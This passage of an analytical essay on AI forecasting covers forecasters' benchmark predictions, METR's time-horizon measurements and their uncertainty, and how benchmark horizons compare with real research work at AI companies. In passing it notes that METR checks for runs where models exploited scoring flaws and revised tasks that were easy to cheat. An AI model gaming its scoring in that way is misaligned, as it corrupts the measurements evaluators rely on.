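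The same forecasters, however, overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar mix of errors in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

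Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters badly underestimated spending on training, also made forecasts about benchmarks. By mid-2025 the institute could compare four of these forecasts with results. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
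| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For MATH, a plain extrapolation would have beaten both groups, even though it would have relied on only two data points, a weak basis for a curve. The tournament opened in June 2022, and Minerva's result came out at the end of that month. The odds of a correct answer had grown almost fourteenfold in about 16 months. Even if the log-odds had grown only half as fast afterwards, the score would have reached about 95% by mid-2025, close to the ceiling that models did reach. The experts gave higher figures, which suggests that knowing the field helped, although they too thought the results unlikely. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded on Planned Obsolescence that language models surprised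 most experts in 2022 and 2023.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in the survey that *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked them to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Start of survey | Median forecast | Result |
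|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast owes a lot to lucky timing. Before 2025 began, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said scored 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement.

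Here plain extrapolation gives a wide range. Starting from 24% and using the slope of 0.15, the old rate of 6 index points a year gives about 44% by the end of 2025, which is nearly right, while the new rate of 14 gives more than 70%, which is far too high. One reason is that the starting point was high. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 10% in Epoch AI's tests. Combining a developer's best result with an independent tester's results mixes two series.

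SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a forecast that overestimated progress. Respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly in the middle of the curve and that many companies train for this benchmark. They also knew that o3 had just raised the record to 71.7%. Extrapolating along a curve with a ceiling of 100% would also have given too high a forecast. The true ceiling is probably lower, since between 5% and 10% of the problems seem to be faulty, and all the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved only 87%. But a lower ceiling doesn't fully explain why the actual score was only 80.9%.

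The forecasters were more clearly at fault for the error on Cybench. Many didn't use the existing trend, arguing only that the test was hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking. Cotra, who finished third of the 421 respondents, erred in the other direction, with forecasts that were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath in 2026

By August 2025, when Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's new panel of experts, GPT-5 had scored 27% on FrontierMath. He predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

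| Forecast for the end of 2026 | FrontierMath score |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% |
| Extrapolation from GPT-5 at 6 index points a year | 57% |
| Extrapolation from GPT-5 at 14 index points a year | 88% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | About 80% |
| Actual score, already by September 2026 | 94% |

Todd's forecast missed by 62 points. About 25 of those points are the gap between his forecast and even the slow trend, so that part was his own error. Another 31 are the gap between the slow and fast trends, and in August 2025 it was reasonable to doubt which would continue. The last 6 are the gap between the fast trend and the actual result. The slope used here relies partly on Cotra's reading from January 2026, but the scores published by August 2025 imply a slope at least as steep.

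He says he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. The halfway point was about 75%. His other explanation, that he underrated small gains at low scores, probably accounts for more of the miss. He also admits that he rushed the forecasts. He made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

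Cotra stayed closer to the trend. In January 2026, the top index score was 154 and growing by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169 for December. Epoch AI's trend line gave 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the line. On FrontierMath, she expected a little less than the index implied because she thought progress would slow near the ceiling, but it didn't. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March she had also decided her time-horizon forecast was much too low.

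In Todd's scoring of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd thinks only one of his own forecasts, for AI revenue in 2026, might prove too high, and he still expects the result to fall within his range. The ranking fits the earlier contests, but he scored a period of unusually fast growth, which favours the boldest forecasters. In 2025, when growth on some benchmarks fell short of expectations, bold forecasters such as Cotra often overshot.

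### Unsolved mathematics

The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

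The institute's panel did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert's chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, as 60% by 2040. One early success doesn't refute that estimate, but 60% spread evenly over the 15 years would be about 4% a year, and the researchers' median date implies only about 2%. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

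Cotra was closer, though still too cautious. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did so in July with perfect scores. She gave it a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI had met this milestone "in spirit" because it had settled more than a dozen real open questions. People still doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Across all her categories, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

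Forecasters could not have replaced these guesses with a plain extrapolation, because there was no series of solved open problems to extend. They could have extrapolated FrontierMath scores and expected models to master the benchmark by about the end of 2026, but they would still have had to guess how much harder it is to find a new proof than to answer a question whose answer someone already knows. Todd expected a large gap between the two. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, the same month AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

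## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than a score on Epoch AI's index, where a 174 ranks a model above its rivals but doesn't show what it can do. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics card, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

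METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and try to finish as quickly as possible, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. For some tasks METR could not get valid times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

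Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that forecasters use for benchmark scores, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. One way to write it is

odds of success = (H / t)^b

where t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

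Here is an example with invented numbers. A model attempts ten tasks of each of three lengths:

| Human time | Tasks solved (invented) | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 1/4 |

Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so b is 1. The curve passes through 50% at two hours, which is the model's 50% time horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve, the two horizons are further apart. If b were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

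The choice of curve doesn't seem to matter much. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, and also tried a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a puzzle takes humans. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. Neither curve explains why models fail at longer tasks.

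The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas the type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of what makes a task hard for a particular model is therefore unrelated to how long it takes a person, and running a model again on the same task adds less information than giving it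 a new one.

METR also warns that the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced member of the team would need less time for the same work. Time horizons for other kinds of work have shown similar exponential growth but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

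### Doubling times in successive versions

The March 2025 paper put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months. METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a particular date.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because their instructions were confusing or their scoring was faulty or easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023, so the long-run trend still relies on the old estimates for the earliest models.

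| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6× |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10× |

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's change of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and admits that it had no strict rule for selecting them.

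But progress also looks faster after 2023 on the original tasks, so the acceleration isn't just a product of the new ones. It also matches the acceleration in Epoch AI's index. Its estimated size depends on the year the fit starts, because a fit that begins in 2024 uses only a few models.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

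Both articles say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. Growth in the update is nearly twice as fast as the original long-run trend, but no faster than METR had already measured for models since 2024. The November figure is therefore evidence that the faster pace has continued rather than increased again.

### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

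To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its runs and tasks and fits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
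| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The interval is wide because the model solved most of the tasks, including long ones. The curve therefore reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, where there are few results to show how quickly the success rate falls.

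A second invented example shows how much a single task can matter. The set has ten tasks of two hours and ten of eight hours, and a model solves nine of the two-hour ones. Its 50% horizon then depends on how many of the eight-hour tasks it solves:

| Eight-hour tasks solved (invented) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 11 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 19 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 86 hours |

Solving seven tasks instead of six raises the estimate by eight hours, but solving eight instead of seven raises it by 67 hours. With eight solved, the curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% only far past the last data point. This also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it.

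METR's remedy is to add longer tasks, and the new tasks in version 1.1 helped, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But long tasks are expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No more models appeared on the chart until the November update. At the current pace, horizons would have more than tripled in those six months.

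METR's intervals leave out a further source of error, because they treat each task's human time as exact. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for models became 14% wider. If all the recorded times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. METR's caution about people unfamiliar with a project suggests that the horizons could instead be too high.

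None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, their times were shorter than a typical professional's would be, and horizons are growing faster than METR reports. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

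### Forecasts of the horizon for 2025 and 2026

Progress since the March 2025 paper has been much faster than its long-run trend. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the best models would have reached between six and seven hours about 19 months later. They reached about 40 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given 27 hours, which is much closer. Forecasters therefore had to decide whether to trust six years of data or the steeper growth of the latest year or two.

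In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied an eight-hour horizon by that month, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours on METR's scale at the time. He estimated that the horizon's doubling time had been about 135 days so far in 2025 and 185 days in 2024, compared with about 210 historically. Opus 4.6 reached an eight-hour horizon in February 2026, about half a year later than those arguments had suggested, though the lower end of its confidence interval was still below eight hours.

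Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite error in January 2026. The best model then was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR released version 1.1, with its faster trend, later that month.

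The next table shows how much her answer depended on the doubling time. Each row starts from METR's revised figure of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and continues to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 22 hours |
| 165 days | 29 hours |
| 131 days | 45 hours |
| 3.6 months | 67 hours |
| 89 days | 122 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for December, 24 hours, was close to the slowest row. In February, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, already half of that. By early March, she no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval was so wide, and relied more on how many long tasks the model had solved. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that METR estimated would take a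 person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

The November reading of about 40 hours is well above her January median and equal to the value she had thought there was only a 20% chance of exceeding, but it is less than half of her March guess. Doubling Opus 4.6's horizon every 3.6 months gives about 96 hours at the end of December, so slightly faster growth would make her March guess right. But the interval around the starting point is 5 to 66 hours, so the same calculation could give anything from about 40 to more than 500 hours. She had foreseen this problem and doubted that her colleagues could build enough hard tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

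In January, as in her 2020 compute model, she underestimated a growth rate. The January error did less damage because she was forecasting only a year ahead and could see within two months that her number was too low. She could correct it because measurements were frequent, although they were less precise by the time they were most interesting.

### Does every doubling mean the same amount of progress?

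To fit its curve, METR assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They inferred each task's difficulty partly from which models solved it, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. It rose fairly steadily for tasks shorter than two minutes or longer than 30 minutes, but hardly rose between those lengths.

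A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, although both steps are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart. In the reanalysis, a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

To check that the new curves weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Their curves had better average scores than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost identical, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise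 the latest horizons.

An earlier paper, *BRIDGE* (2026), fitted a straight line to the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Despite the apparent conflict, both results can be true. The flat stretch covers about four doublings in a range of more than 12, so a straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in the middle.

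Nguyen and Fithian question the use of human time as the unit, but they don't challenge the exponential growth itself. The method never uses the models' release dates, so it doesn't force the points to form a straight line over time. Their analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on a conversion into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own horizons did.

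METR's chart can therefore be read as showing a steady rise in ability, much like Epoch AI's index, but with ability converted into task length at an average rate. That rate is roughly right for most lengths but wrong between two and 30 minutes. While the best models were in that range, mostly in 2023 and 2024, a steady rise in ability would have lengthened the true horizon unusually fast. The claim that AI has improved steadily on these tasks still holds, but the length of the tasks it can complete has only approximately doubled on a regular schedule.

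This matters more for the future than for the past, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than those in the set. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve might flatten or steepen again. If it flattens, a small improvement in the models will make the horizon jump. If it steepens, the horizon will seem to stall even if the models improve as fast as before.

### Tasks of a month or more

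If the latest trend continued, models would complete tasks as long as a working month (167 hours), the threshold used in the March 2025 paper, by the spring or summer of 2027. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven months at the current pace. The 2027 date is about a year before the earliest in the range that METR's researchers calculated from their original data. If every horizon is too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only four months. If each doubling beyond a week requires twice as much improvement as before, reaching a working month would take 15 months instead of seven.

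Cotra suspects that the concept may stop working at about this length. It makes little sense to split the repair of a single bug among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory system. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred 30-second tasks. METR already applies this principle to its own tasks and would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work.

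If most long projects can be divided like this, there may be a threshold at around two weeks of work. Models that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could then take on software projects of any size, with some models dividing up the work and others carrying out the pieces. This would give forecasters a reason to expect a particular time horizon to matter, which they have lacked so far. Extrapolating to tasks of a year or ten years would then be pointless, because task length would no longer be an obstacle.

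Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't might take two months. But she thinks it could work for many software projects, since AI systems can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience for. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a team of people would take, so that work that is merely large would count as less difficult. The threshold also depends on reliability, because a manager who gives 80-hour tasks to models that fail half the time has to find out which tasks failed. A program can check the results of METR's software tasks, but models still do worse than people on the judgment tasks in the November update. Naam argues from company data that models' horizons on real research work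 are far shorter.

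## From benchmark scores to real work

A forecaster could correctly predict every benchmark score for the next five years and still not know when AI will do most economically valuable work, because nobody knows which score corresponds to that outcome. That score is the threshold in the formula that turns an indicator into a date, so a correct growth rate is not enough. METR developed the time horizon partly because, as it wrote in 2025, the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was unclear.

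Someone who guessed in 2024 that a score of 90% on FrontierMath would mean AGI would have expected AGI by September 2026. But that month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The threshold may have been too low, in which case a higher score on a harder test would indicate AGI. Or the benchmark may leave out part of the work, in which case no score on it would be enough. For example, a calculator gets every sum right, but we can't use that to predict when a machine could run an accounts department.

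### Why benchmarks favour work that a program can check

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most benchmarks consist of tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A large part of the reason is the time it takes to score runs by hand. Six attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks make 1,368 runs per model. A program can score them all quickly, but a person who spent half an hour on each would need four months of full-time work.

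Reinforcement learning, like benchmarks, needs tasks that a program can score, because the program has to determine which of a model's attempts to reward. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models therefore get the most practice at the kind of work that benchmarks measure, and their scores can rise faster than their ability at other work.

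Even in programming, software projects would not accept many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests, according to work listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). However, checkable tasks can be very long. METR (2026) described a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. By June, agents could complete some versions of this task that would take a person weeks. The same agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

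### Tests of judgment

METR added judgment tasks to its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. A design could perhaps be borderline acceptable without being one that METR would use. Three verbal grades are too few to fit a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

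In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a similar ability quantitatively. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers had a strong preference. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

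With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the model's 60% score runs from about 50% to 70%. The model is probably worse than the researchers and may be hardly better than chance. A benchmark this small can't distinguish a model that improved to 65% from one that didn't improve, so it can't yet serve as a leading indicator.

Some evidence from practice suggests that the gap is closing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

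### Single answers and consistent ones

A high score can also hide unreliability. If a model answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right 86% of the time, and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time.

Mistakes matter less than that in real projects, since an agent can notice and fix them. Still, a forecaster can't tell from a 97% score whether the model is ready to work unsupervised, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which no benchmark measures.

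### Whether AI speeds up programmers

A more direct approach is to let people use AI on some of their work and not on the rest. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. This happened even though many of them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an impressive time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks.

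METR began a follow-up later that year. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer supervises four agents for an hour and finishes four tasks, each task is recorded as taking an hour, although the developer spent only an hour on all four.

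For these reasons, METR now considers this design unreliable. In the best controlled evidence, AI went from slowing down experienced programmers to probably speeding them up within about a year, but that evidence predates the models with week-long horizons.

### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam compares benchmark results with records of what agents do inside AI companies. He converts a model's score on Epoch AI's index into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find at 80% success, then divides that by the length of real task that the company's agents complete 80% of the time. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's real work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

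OpenAI's method is quite unlike METR's. An AI classifier goes through researchers' sessions with coding agents, decides whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. So a model supplies both the success rates and the task lengths, whereas METR scores runs with programs and times people on most of its tasks. The Rundown AI gives these success rates from the company's November report:

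| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can fit METR's curve through each pair of figures by placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
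| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are rough because they are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, but 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The fit also helps explain why he found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and their horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update.

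Some of the change may come from the tasks researchers assign. The Rundown AI cautions that the mix shifted between March and October. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. If researchers went from an even split between checks and complex coding to 70% checks, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 63% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI did see a notable increase in training-run monitoring between January and August.

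Google's figures come from the publications for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has automated some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that people remain involved. This fits Naam's view of the present but doesn't confirm the figure of 41.

### Three replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections, none of which explains the whole gap on its own. One is that Epoch AI's index is a poor basis for the comparison. He converted index scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements of these models, and the conversion adds error. But the index has recently risen 14 points a year while METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. To explain a 33-fold gap, the index score for OpenAI's model would have to be about 21 points too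 high, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's real work with the benchmark ability of its own model. Outsiders also can't check how far ahead Anthropic is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be converted into a time horizon.

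The third is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, while METR removes broken tasks from its set. If a fifth of OpenAI's requests at every length were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 58% and 44% and the fitted 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold.

The two sources may also count human time differently, which could matter more. METR times people who are new to a project. On some tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, an hour by its estimate could equal 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. Together with the impossible requests, even a factor of 5 would reduce the gap to about 2.5-fold. It is unclear whether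 the classifier works this way, so the gap in actual ability could be anywhere from small to very large.

Human help also complicates the comparison. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If the 35% for October counts only tasks that agents finished alone, and the need for help had not changed, agents and people together would have completed at least 70%. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description and a 12-minute horizon can both be accurate, because the description covers tasks the system can sometimes complete, while the horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five.

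### What the gap means for dates

If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but grow equally fast, real-work horizons are five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI systems reach a given task length in real work 18 months after they reach it on the benchmark. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the lag is about three years. Someone who accepts Naam's ratio but not his claim about growth would add one and a half to three years to a forecast based on benchmarks.

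A slower growth rate would matter much more, since real-work horizons still have far to go. The table shows how long they would take to grow from Naam's 12 minutes at 80% success to a working day and a working month.

| Doubling time | To 8 hours | To 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 months | 2.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 19 months | 8.4 years | 15 years |

At the fastest of these growth rates, the benchmark horizon would rise from 26.7 hours to a working month in under ten months. Starting from the lower real-work horizon would delay that by about two years. Slower growth, with a doubling every 19 months, would add another 12 years.

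The slow row has the weakest support because it comes from a curve fitted to two points in each of two months, with a changing mix of tasks. Difficulty also may not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty in METR's tasks is flat between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true of work inside OpenAI, a small improvement in the models could raise the horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

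The growth rate on benchmarks is better established than the level, as ErnestScribbler found for METR's horizons, but neither is well established for real work. A company could properly measure the growth rate on real work by saving a few hundred of its researchers' past requests, including the ones that failed, and giving them to every new model.

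## What timeline forecasts rely on now

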